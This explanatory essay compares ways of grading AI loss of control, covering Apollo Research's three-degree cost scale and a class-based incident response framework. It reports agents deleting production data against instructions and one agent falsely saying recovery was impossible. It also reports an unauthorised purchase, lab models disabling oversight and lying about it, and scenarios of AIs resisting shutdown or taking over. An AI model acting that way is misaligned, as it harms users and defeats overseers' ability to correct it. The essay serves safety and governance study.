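# Degrees of AI loss of control: scales from minor deviation to bounded and strict loss

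## What loss of control means, and why a yes-or-no definition falls short

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who raised it in the early decades of computing. The worry has become practical since companies began to deploy AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Legislators have also begun to write the term into law, and in 2025 California required developers to report certain loss-of-control events.

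Writers on the subject agree on roughly that much, but they disagree about how bad and how lasting the situation must be to count as loss of control. Definitions from other industries are little help because they vary so widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one to borrow and found that in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, in car safety a vehicle yawing off the driver's intended path, and in the nuclear sector either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

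### Two definitions and one disobedient agent

Two definitions of AI loss of control carry particular weight because large groups of experts and officials revised each one over several drafts. One is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety rules, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and define it as "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters expected these rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, the makers of the most advanced models.

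The rival definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI science that over 100 experts help to produce, including nominees of some 30 countries. It defined loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the next year's edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the phrase in their chapter on the subject, so that regaining control had to be "either extremely costly or impossible". That edition's executive summary and glossary keep the older words, and so does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from that August.

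This small edit addresses a gap that Stix and colleagues had pointed out. "No clear path" left it unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control, but only with enormous difficulty and expense. Under the 2026 wording, it does. (Stix belonged to the writing group for that edition.) However, nobody has put a figure on "extremely costly", so there is still room to disagree about which cases qualify.

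Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to inspect a company's database and change nothing, but the agent deletes several tables. Within a few hours, the engineer notices, switches the agent off, withdraws its password and restores the tables from a backup.

For a few minutes the engineer could not reliably direct the agent, though the engineer could still shut it down and the developer could still modify the model. Because the Code's wording uses "or", that one failure is arguably enough to count as loss of control. The case does not count under either wording of the international report, because the way to regain control was obvious and easy.

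Stix and colleagues cite a very similar real case, in which a coding system wiped an entire live production database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. They reach the same split verdict. They also suggest that a model that cheats on a test to inflate its score could already qualify under the Code, because the user has failed to direct it to do the task.

But that reading has limits, because the Code's drafters were describing a category of risk for companies to assess, not a way to label incidents. They also told readers to settle doubtful cases by looking at the probability and severity of harm, and at the AI Act's notion of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. An incident that disrupts one engineer's morning has no such impact. The sentence can cover the case if read by itself, but a regulator would have good reason to ignore the incident.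 The Code does not require loss of control to be permanent. It lists difficulty of reversal only as one of several features that help mark a risk as systemic.

### What a single term costs

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting loss of control. One practitioner complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". It technically includes both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources around the world. These cases call for different kinds of detection and government response.

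Many cases fall between these two. According to Bollinger and colleagues, in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix, judged that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. A yes-or-no definition of loss of control must either give this outage the same label as human extinction or group it with the engineer's deleted tables, though it was much worse than that.

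A low threshold for loss of control produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf": if officials keep hearing that control has failed, and each time somebody has simply switched the system off, they may come to regard the whole subject as speculative. A high threshold excludes events that fall short of catastrophe, so people may overlook the early warnings among them. Bengio and colleagues, for example, discuss today's unintended AI behaviour in a chapter on reliability, separate from loss of control. Their loss-of-control chapter does cover warning signs from laboratory experiments, in which models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But a reader could not use this classification to count the partial losses of control in a given year.

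Lesser events also deserve attention because evidence about loss of control has to come from them if the full-scale event cannot provide it in advance. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 experimental studies. None achieved high external validity, meaning confidence that the result would hold outside the laboratory. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties, because nobody should stage a real loss of control.

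### The case for keeping the name for the worst

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the "extremely costly or impossible" wording because it excludes lesser failures. He grants that those failures are concerning but argues that catastrophic ones merit different treatment and urgency. This makes sense for someone planning for network and power shutdowns, since a single emergency plan for both deleted tables and a global crisis would probably not work well for either.

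The threshold view has also been useful. In the older safety literature, a sufficiently capable system either remained under human control or did not. Bollinger and colleagues prefer a graded view, but they credit the threshold framing with establishing alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) as a research priority.

Loss of control may differ in kind from lesser failures. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system which actively resists correction is qualitatively harder to recover from than one which merely behaves unpredictably. If they are right, even many database mishaps are not equivalent to one such system, and putting both on the same scale suggests a continuity that nobody has demonstrated. Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, but say it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything more harmful.

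A broad definition could also dilute the term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as a matter of degree rather than a binary state, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. On this definition, the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. That may well be true, but a minister who hears "loss of control" used for both a long-standing condition of modern life and the end of humanity could reasonably stop paying attention.

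However, most of this concerns what to call loss of control, and much less of it concerns whether to grade it. Gruetzemacher himself sorts catastrophic incidents into severity classes, so a narrow definition still leaves differences to rank. A scale can also include grades that don't count as loss of control. Apollo's three categories are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, and deviation falls outside the term. The point about differences in kind still holds, and any scale has to allow for it, because the step from one grade to the next may be enormous.

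### Active and passive loss

The engineer's agent ignored an instruction but did not oppose the off switch. In active loss of control, a system works against oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it or preventing them from shutting it down. The House of Lords Library, a UK parliamentary research service, notes that people may cause this deliberately, by designing a system to be hard to control in order to do harm or to protect it from interference. It can also be unintended, when a system's behaviour conflicts with what its makers wanted. Researchers have focused mostly on unintended active loss.

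Passive loss of control occurs when people hand over important decisions that then become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to supervise properly, even if the machine doesn't resist. Competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, keeps them from noticing. Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss out of their loss-of-control chapter and treat similar problems under human autonomy. There they report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. That drop is far from civilisational decline, but it shows how the process might start.

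A yes-or-no definition is hardest to apply to passive loss, because no single day marks the change. A hospital or a ministry can retain every formal power to switch a system off while losing the staff who could do the work without it, so switching it off becomes more disruptive each year. Whether control is gone depends on when one asks and how much disruption one is willing to accept.

Some researchers define loss of control by the conditions that produce it rather than by its outcome. In 2026, Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a definition that, according to Gruetzemacher's summary, combines misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Corrigibility is its willingness to accept correction, including shutdown, so the danger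 comes from a lack of it. Empowerment is how much the system can do in the world, given its abilities and the access people have granted it.

The engineer's agent was misaligned, at least for the morning, and had enough power to delete live data. If loss of control requires all the conditions at once, this case falls short only because the agent accepted shutdown. An agent that behaved identically and then hid a copy of itself would differ in the respect that matters most. Each condition can also be met to different degrees.

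### What a scale can measure

Anyone who grades loss of control has to decide what the grades measure, and the candidates do not move together.

Severity, the most familiar measure, is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to stop. Stix and colleagues divide this into two tasks, preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and interrupting the harmful process it has already begun. For example, a system that releases a computer worm may be easy to switch off, while the worm goes on spreading. They compare the process to a row of falling dominoes. Persistence covers how hard it is to stop more dominoes from falling, but not how hard it is to stand the fallen ones up again.

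Recoverability is whether people can regain control, and what that would take. It differs from repairing the damage, since an operator may regain full command of a system in seconds but never get the deleted records back. It also differs from severity. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observed that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a copy of a model could run on rented servers that nobody can trace and do nothing except pay its own bills, in which case it would be beyond recovery but harm no one. Gruetzemacher likewise expects some irrecoverable losses to stop short of extinction, though he thinks most would lock in a poor future.

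Two further measures do not depend on consequences. One is the system's behaviour. A model that tries and fails to disable its monitor has done no harm and left nothing to recover from, yet most people would want to know about the attempt. The other is how widespread the behaviour is. If an agent conceals its actions at one company, the cause may be an odd set-up, but the same concealment across thousands of deployments suggests that the cause lies in the model.

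A grade also depends on whose control is being graded. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a customer may be unable to stop an agent that the cloud company hosting it can disconnect in a minute. The same incident would then get a high grade for the customer and a low one for the host.

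Finally, the grades are ordinal, meaning that they rank cases but don't measure how far apart they are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness works the same way. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because each scratches the one before, but the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is several times the gap between topaz and corundum. Similarly, a grade 2 loss of control is worse than a grade 1 but not necessarily twice as bad, and no number of grade 1 incidents adds up to a grade 2. When cases are graded on several measures, even their order can be unclear. If one incident did more harm and another was harder to stop, ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each measure. An agency could sensibly publish the number of incidents in each grade per year, but an average grade would be meaningless because the distances between grades are undefined.

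## Apollo Research's three degrees: deviation, bounded and strict

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues published a scale that grades events by severity and persistence, meaning how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it does not count as loss of control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Human extinction would be an example.

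*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes its scale as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The scale is mainly meant to give officials separate words for outcomes that need separate treatment. Apollo did put numbers on it, though, and anyone grading a particular incident has to know what those numbers measure.

### A deleted database and a carton of eggs

Both of the deviations that Stix and colleagues describe happened. In the one mentioned earlier, a coding agent made by Replit wiped a production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent ran unauthorised commands and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the rollback function could not restore the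 data, which he recovered himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems and build a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code.

The other deviation involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his logins for grocery delivery services so it could search, without thinking about the fact that this also let it use the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen there without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the charge as $31.43. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before any purchase,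 and told the Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The harm in both cases was small and ended quickly. Lemkin's success in restoring the data does not affect the grade, because persistence on this scale measures only how hard it is to stop further harm, and there was none to stop once the agent had finished deleting. Even if the records had been lost permanently, the event would still have been a deviation, provided the loss stayed below about $1.4 billion.

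### A security system that locks out its owners

The main example of bounded loss of control is "CyberChain Reaction", a fictional scenario in a 2025 essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In the scenario, organisations rapidly adopt an AI system for computer security because it greatly reduces incidents, and by 2027 it runs across many sectors of the economy. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It classes slow human decisions as a risk, locks administrators out and treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in firmware and backups and resists removal, so recovery is slow and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

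Stix and colleagues grade this as bounded because the people in the story get their systems back, although they have no clear way to do so during the crisis. They also give a military example, in which an AI system escalates a conflict until both sides bomb each other. The devastation would be great, but in most cases it would stay within one region and eventually end.

Strict loss of control has no such end. Stix and colleagues define its boundary by existential catastrophe, which in the literature on extreme risks means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One of their sources is *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and drones kill the few survivors. Stix and colleagues argue that each state has a selfish reason to care how others manage their AI systems, because a strict loss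 of control would affect every country but events in only one or a few could set it off.

### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues based these degrees on what AI researchers mean when they describe loss of control in detail. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters.

Apollo Research first checked whether each work contained a scenario, meaning a detailed story or argument that explained how an outcome came about. It then checked whether the scenario concerned loss of control. Most of the works never used that phrase, so Apollo compared each scenario with four definitions, taken from the EU's Code of Practice, the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Forty scenarios could reasonably fit at least one definition. Of these, only 12 described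 the outcome precisely enough for Apollo to estimate its cost in dollars.

Twelve scenarios are few to base a scale on, and they are not all independent, since they come from only eight works. Kalra and Boudreaux's essay supplies three, and a 2023 paper on societal risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell supplies another three, so four people wrote half of the scenarios.

The last filter also favoured certain kinds of disaster. Four of the twelve scenarios end in human extinction, and Apollo Research acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually simple to calculate. The scale is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers worry about each degree, since it reflects only the scenarios whose cost could be estimated.

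### Turning dollars into a score

Stix and colleagues needed a common unit for events as different as a blackout and a war, and they chose economic impact. They reason that more severe events generally cost more because they affect more people or affect them more badly, and they cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes. They also reason that more persistent events, which are harder to interrupt, last longer and so have more time to do damage. Longer blackouts cost more than shorter ones, and there is similar evidence for heatwaves, recessions and banking crises.

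Half of the twelve estimates come from existing figures for the same or a similar disaster, and the authors worked out the other half on the back of an envelope. They then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The logarithm is base 10, so it is 6 for $1 million and 9 for $1 billion. The denominator is the logarithm of $550 trillion (5.5 × 10^14 dollars), the chosen top of the scale, and is about 14.74. A loss of $1 million scores 100 × 6 / 14.74, or about 41. A loss of $1 scores 0, Fowler's eggs score 10, $1.4 billion scores 62, $30 billion scores 71 and $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points.

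These are the authors' estimates for all twelve scenarios, with the score that the formula gives for each:

| Scenario | What the authors costed | Estimate | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system copies itself and steals money | The money stolen | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| Email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | One more US adult in a hundred with an anxiety disorder, for a year | $6.3 billion | 66 | Bounded |
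| Systems managing the power grid cause long blackouts | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AI sets off clashes between the US and China | Trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| CyberChain Reaction | A severe hurricane striking the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorist groups release bioweapons | The Covid-19 pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
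| A production network that people struggle to shut down | A 15% fall in world output, as in 1929–32 | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of world wealth and an older estimate based on $50,000 a life | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

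Some of these estimates are very rough. To estimate the cost of CyberChain Reaction, Apollo Research averaged two hypothetical cases, one in which Hurricane Sandy struck the entire United States and one in which Hurricane Maria did. The Sandy case came to $1.28 trillion. Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output, and the same share of US output is $25.4 trillion.

The high estimate is 20 times the low one, but the difference hardly matters for the grade. On the logarithmic scale the two estimates score 82 and 91, both far from either boundary. The wide grades are a strength of the method, because a cost estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still put most of these scenarios in the right grade.

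The grades are weakest for two scenarios near the line between deviation and bounded loss of control. The grade for the email scenario depends on a number that Apollo Research had to make up, a rise of one percentage point in the share of US adults with an anxiety disorder. With a rise of a fifth of a point, the cost would have been under $1.3 billion and the scenario would have been a deviation. Apollo Research describes its assumption as conservative because it leaves out the rest of the world, and that may be right.

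The paper is also inconsistent about which scenario is the cheapest. A footnote to the formula gives a range of $30 billion to $550 trillion for the plotted scenarios, while the appendix includes estimates of $3 billion and $6.3 billion. All of these sums are above the line, so the grades don't change, but using the appendix's estimates shrinks the gap between the line and the nearest scenario from a factor of about 21 to a factor of about 2.

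### Where the $1.4 billion line comes from

In *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), the US Department of Homeland Security listed the kinds of event that could test the whole country's preparedness and set a minimum size for many of them. A cyberattack against data, for example, had to cause losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adopted that figure, adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion and named it the national risk assessment threshold.

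It was the highest economic threshold in the document. Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires qualified at $100 million. A cyberattack with physical effects qualified at either $100 million or a single death. The department set no minimum for some events because it judged that their psychological impact could make them national events even if few people died and little money was lost.

For a deleted database, an attack on data is the closest comparison on the list, and Apollo defends the line as a way to exclude events with limited harm and easy containment. The line fits less well when an AI system controls something physical. Suppose a malfunctioning agent disrupts a city's water treatment, killing 20 people and causing $200 million of damage before engineers disconnect it. An attack with those consequences would have been well over the department's threshold, but under Apollo's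 line the event is a deviation. Counting the deaths would not change that, since 20 lives at $50,000 each add only $1 million.

The department had refused to price deaths in this way. Its assessment reported loss of life, injuries, economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separately, because the participants thought they could not feasibly be combined into a single metric. Stix and colleagues used one economic threshold from that assessment as the boundary for every kind of harm. They mention other measures of severity, such as how badly each affected person's health has suffered or how much wellbeing people have lost, but leave that work to others.

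Apollo Research also based the threshold on the United States, because most of the literature sets its scenarios there. A loss of $1 billion that the US government could absorb might be a national emergency in a small country. Governments could address this by setting their own thresholds, but two governments could then grade the same incident differently.

### The line at the top

Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe, and say the upper boundary on their graph is only illustrative. It is based on a price for extinction that averages two very different quantities: the world's total wealth, about $487 trillion, all of which would be lost if nobody were left to own it, and a $600 trillion estimate that the American judge Richard Posner made in 2004 by valuing a life at $50,000.

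The upper line would stop making sense if a life were valued differently. US regulators commonly use values of around $10 million or more when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, a virus that killed two billion people would cost $20,000 trillion, about 36 times the sum that marks extinction on Apollo's scale. The event would still be bounded, because most of humanity would survive and could eventually stop the virus.

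The formula also reduces the most important differences to a few points. Using the paper's figures, the death of a quarter to a third of humanity scores 96 and the death of everyone scores 100. Anybody who cares about the survival of the species will think that gap far too small. In practice, permanence separates strict from bounded events, and the dollar figure adds nothing. That is probably for the best, and the paper's verbal definition of the strict degree works well without it.

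### One figure on two axes

The scale's central graph plots severity against persistence. Because the scenarios rarely include much detail about persistence, Apollo Research used the same dollar estimate for both axes, calling the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios it plotted. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph shows only one measurement.

The argument for doing so is that an event that is hard to stop will tend to cost more. But a high cost does not show that an event was hard to stop, since a lot of damage can happen quickly. A trading agent could lose $10 billion in ten minutes and then shut down at the first command. It would score 68 on both axes and count as bounded, despite being easy to contain. The untraceable copy of a model that only pays its own bills would score as a deviation because it costs almost nothing, although nobody can stop it.

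The twelve scenarios contain similar mismatches. In the one with the lowest estimated cost, an AI system hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, bribes people to approve its work, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to interfere. This sounds extremely hard to stop, but it has the lowest persistence score of the twelve because the authors counted only the stolen money. In the email scenario, people take years to notice the problem, but the estimate covers one year. The production network scenario causes decades of economic dislocation, but its estimate, which the authors call extremely conservative, is based on the first three years of the Great Depression. In each case, the estimate omits or shortens the event's duration, which was supposed to connect persistence with cost.

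CyberChain Reaction has a similar problem. A hurricane is a reasonable guide to the cost of closed ports and hospitals without power. But a hurricane passes on its own, and the estimate includes nothing for the hardest task in the scenario, which is removing an AI system that has hidden in the backups.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that none of their boundaries is exact and that the purpose is to "provide intuitions" for talking about loss of control. They also put work on scenarios where severity and persistence diverge first on their list of open research questions. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, because a minister can understand the difference between a mishap, a containable disaster and the end of humanity without knowing the formula. It is a weaker defence of the graph, because a reader who sees two axes will naturally assume that somebody measured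 both.

At least one later description of the scale, by Uuk and colleagues, treats severity and persistence as independent. It summarises deviation as low on both, bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high on both. The original scale describes bounded events as difficult to contain and gives each of them the same score for persistence as for severity. Bollinger and colleagues stay closer to the original, describing bounded loss of control as "difficult but not impossible to contain".

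The choice of wording affects how scenarios are graded. Under the wording in Uuk and colleagues' paper, the trading agent clearly counts as bounded loss of control, but CyberChain Reaction, in which the AI resists removal, has no obvious grade. A planner who reads "low persistence" might also conclude that bounded events are easy to switch off, and prepare too little for those that aren't.

### An empty bottom grade and a very wide middle

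Of the twelve scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for events above a certain size, which is their main reason for leaving deviations out.

This inference has some merit, because two of the four definitions that the authors used as a filter, those in the EU Code and the Senate bill, are broad enough to admit minor events, yet no small scenario appeared. But the authors had chosen works that discuss the implications of future AI progress and capabilities that could undermine human control, and people who write about these subjects rarely write detailed scenarios about minor errors, such as a wrong grocery order. The absence of small events is therefore weak evidence of how anyone defines "loss of control", especially as most of these works do not use the term.

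The bottom grade therefore has a definition and two real examples, but no data. It also covers a large part of the scale, since it includes every event that scores below 62.

The middle grade, bounded loss of control, has the opposite problem of being too broad. It runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a ratio of nearly 400,000 to one. It includes both a $3 billion theft, which a large bank might survive, and a plague that kills more than two billion people. An official who hears only that a loss of control is "bounded" knows that it is serious and will end, but not whether to contact the financial regulator or evacuate the capital.

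Apollo Research describes the three degrees as qualitatively distinct, but the distinctions do not come from the data. The widest gap among the twelve scenarios is within the bounded degree, between the email assistants at $6.3 billion and the blackouts at $2.26 trillion, which cost more than 350 times as much. With so few scenarios, that gap may well be an accident. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from disaster planning, and the boundary between bounded and strict loss of control comes from philosophy. Both would be in the same place if Apollo Research had found a completely different set of scenarios.

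The boundaries are still useful because existing institutions already plan for national emergencies, and the line between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters is worth drawing wherever the examples fall. Stix and colleagues expect further research to produce finer categories, particularly within the bounded grade. Until then, the scale is better for classifying events than for comparing two bounded ones. They also note that a scenario can cascade from one degree into the next, so an event that looks like a deviation in its first hour may deserve another grade by the end of the week.

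### Permanent loss without extinction

The most serious omission is human disempowerment. Suppose AI systems permanently took over government and the economy but kept everyone fed, housed and reasonably healthy. People could never again change the direction of their society. It is hard to think of a clearer loss of control, yet few people would die and the economy might grow.

The scale does not clearly classify such a case. In one passage, Stix and colleagues write that the upper boundary marks the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", and by that description the case is strict. But their executive summary defines strict events as those that result in human extinction, which would exclude it. The formula cannot be used either, because there would be no economic loss to enter if the economy grew.

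Apollo Research deliberately excluded disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain for a method that depends on costs. But two of the four strict scenarios on its graph come from arguments about disempowerment. One is from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will probably disempower humanity permanently and compares the outcome to what humans have done to chimpanzees. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, so Apollo costed the scenario as extinction. It did the same with a scenario by Joseph Carlsmith, although he described extinction as only one prominent route to disempowerment.

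Slower losses of control fit the three degrees even less well. Bollinger and colleagues discuss Apollo's degrees alongside the argument for gradual disempowerment, which holds that ordinary improvements in AI could slowly remove people from the systems that govern their lives, even if no AI tried to seize power. Chin and colleagues also describe a gradual erosion of humanity's control, and argue that what humans cannot do matters more than what AI systems can do. Such a process may contain no event to grade. The national risk assessment behind the lower line could not have covered one either, because the Department of Homeland Security included only events with a distinct beginning and end, and left out economic and social trends.

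Stix and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say exactly when control was lost, and they list how to measure disempowerment without extinction among their open questions. But this gap is central to the subject, because a scale of loss of control ought to cover cases in which people lose control but lose nothing else.

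### Deviations as early warnings

Besides the evidence from the twelve scenarios, Stix and colleagues have a legal reason for not counting deviations as loss of control. A deviation such as an unwanted egg delivery would plainly fail the EU Code's test of market impact. They also want the term to direct attention to events that need a large response. Apollo Research warns that confusing the degrees could lead officials to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

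Apollo Research also says that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for bounded or strict loss of control, so even minor ones are worth tracking. But most deviations lead to nothing worse, and the scale doesn't separate out the ones that are warnings. It gives every low-harm, easily stopped event the same grade, whether the cause was badly made software or a system that had begun to work against the people in charge of it.

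The incident with Lemkin's database illustrates the problem. It counts as minor because the harm was small and brief. But the agent's false claim that a rollback would not work is more interesting to anyone looking for early warnings. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made this up or did not know about the recovery options. Ignorance could be addressed with better documentation, but it would be much more worrying if the agent had misled its user about how to undo its actions. The two cases would still get the same score because the harm would be the same.

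Apollo Research raises two open questions about this. The first is which types of deviation are likely to be warning shots and what response these should trigger, and the second is which indicators could identify such cases. Any answer will have to consider how the system behaved, because the dollar cost of a deviation carries almost no information about what the same system might do with more access.

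### The same precautions for every degree

After presenting their scale, Stix and colleagues give practical advice that focuses more on the circumstances in which people use an AI system than on the system itself. They recommend examining its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do with them). They advise organisations to decide whether a setting such as a power grid, a military operation or an AI laboratory is high-stakes, to check whether one failure could spread to connected systems, and then to grant only the access that the task requires. For example, they would deny an email assistant general internet access and let it archive messages but not delete them. In a few settings, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would reject deployment whatever the benefits. They expect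 commercial and strategic pressure to weaken these limits until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a loss of control.

This is sensible advice, and Replit's fixes after the database deletion were in the same spirit. But Apollo Research sets deviations aside and gives a single checklist for bounded and strict loss of control, so an organisation that fears a $3 billion theft would work through the same questions as one that fears extinction. Apollo Research states that each degree calls for different legal obligations, standards and operational responses, but does not specify what these should be.

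## Grading by the cost of regaining control, with a response for each class

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework that grades an incident by what people would have to do to regain control of the AI system, and assigns a response to each grade. Like Apollo Research's scale, it separates disasters that people can contain from those they cannot. Officials can use the grades to judge roughly how much of the country's infrastructure it would be worth switching off, but the framework doesn't convert the harm into a score.

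### Costly or impossible, accidental or adversarial

The framework starts by splitting Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly or impossible" definition into two cases. If regaining control is impossible, people can only reduce the danger beforehand. If it is extremely costly, they can manage the incident. They first contain the system by stopping it from acting freely, then neutralize the threat so that the system cannot resume once they lift the restrictions, and finally repair the damage.

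Gruetzemacher divides the costly incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely, and the harm stops when somebody breaks the connections between them. In an adversarial loss, the AI system adapts to what the responders do and works against them.

Both kinds of incident fall into one of three classes:

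| Class | What the incident merits | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, without significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, disrupting at most one data centre |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting network links, disabling autonomous robots |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and halting production |

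The limit is set at one data centre because Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for one facility would usually involve many agents acting together or copies running in many places. Closing two or three data centres would then seldom be enough, so the step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be large. He acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are not sharp, and intends each step to represent roughly a tenfold difference in severity.

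Class 0 incidents can still do serious damage. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a rogue agent spreads malware around the world before people detect and terminate it. This example shows a problem with the definitions, because terminating the agent was easy and it is hard to see why regaining control was "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher says that incidents in every class can meet that description, but he also includes in Class 0 events that a developer can stop trivially. Both statements can be true only if the cost of regaining control includes the damage done in the meantime, which mixes recoverability with severity.

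### Circuit breakers and escalation ladders

For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. US stock exchanges, for example, normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Nuclear reactors have a similar mechanism called a scram, which rapidly shuts down the chain reaction when instruments detect unsafe conditions. In both cases the danger comes from a process that is running too fast, so interrupting it helps even before anyone knows the cause.

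An unnecessary stock-market halt also does little harm, because investors lose only a quarter of an hour, so it is reasonable to let a machine decide when to halt trading. Gruetzemacher suggests similar mechanisms for AI, such as limits on how quickly autonomous systems can make decisions. He wants them to fail safe, disconnecting the AI system if the breaker itself stops working.

A quick reset is a disadvantage against an adversary because it restores the system's freedom before anyone has dealt with the threat. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher therefore borrows the escalation ladder from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. Officials begin with isolation and monitoring, and move to network shutdowns and then power cuts only if they have to. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government and stays in force until somebody has verified that it is no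 longer needed. In a nuclear crisis, the ladder serves partly to show resolve to the other side, but here it mainly keeps the response proportionate and ensures that somebody with the proper authority has approved it.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because people already accept them in markets and power grids. Escalation is harder because it requires national security authority, and the law provides little of that for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None of those in force covered the servers that run a deployed agent, the computing hardware or the power supply, which are what a Class 1 or Class 2 response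 would shut down.

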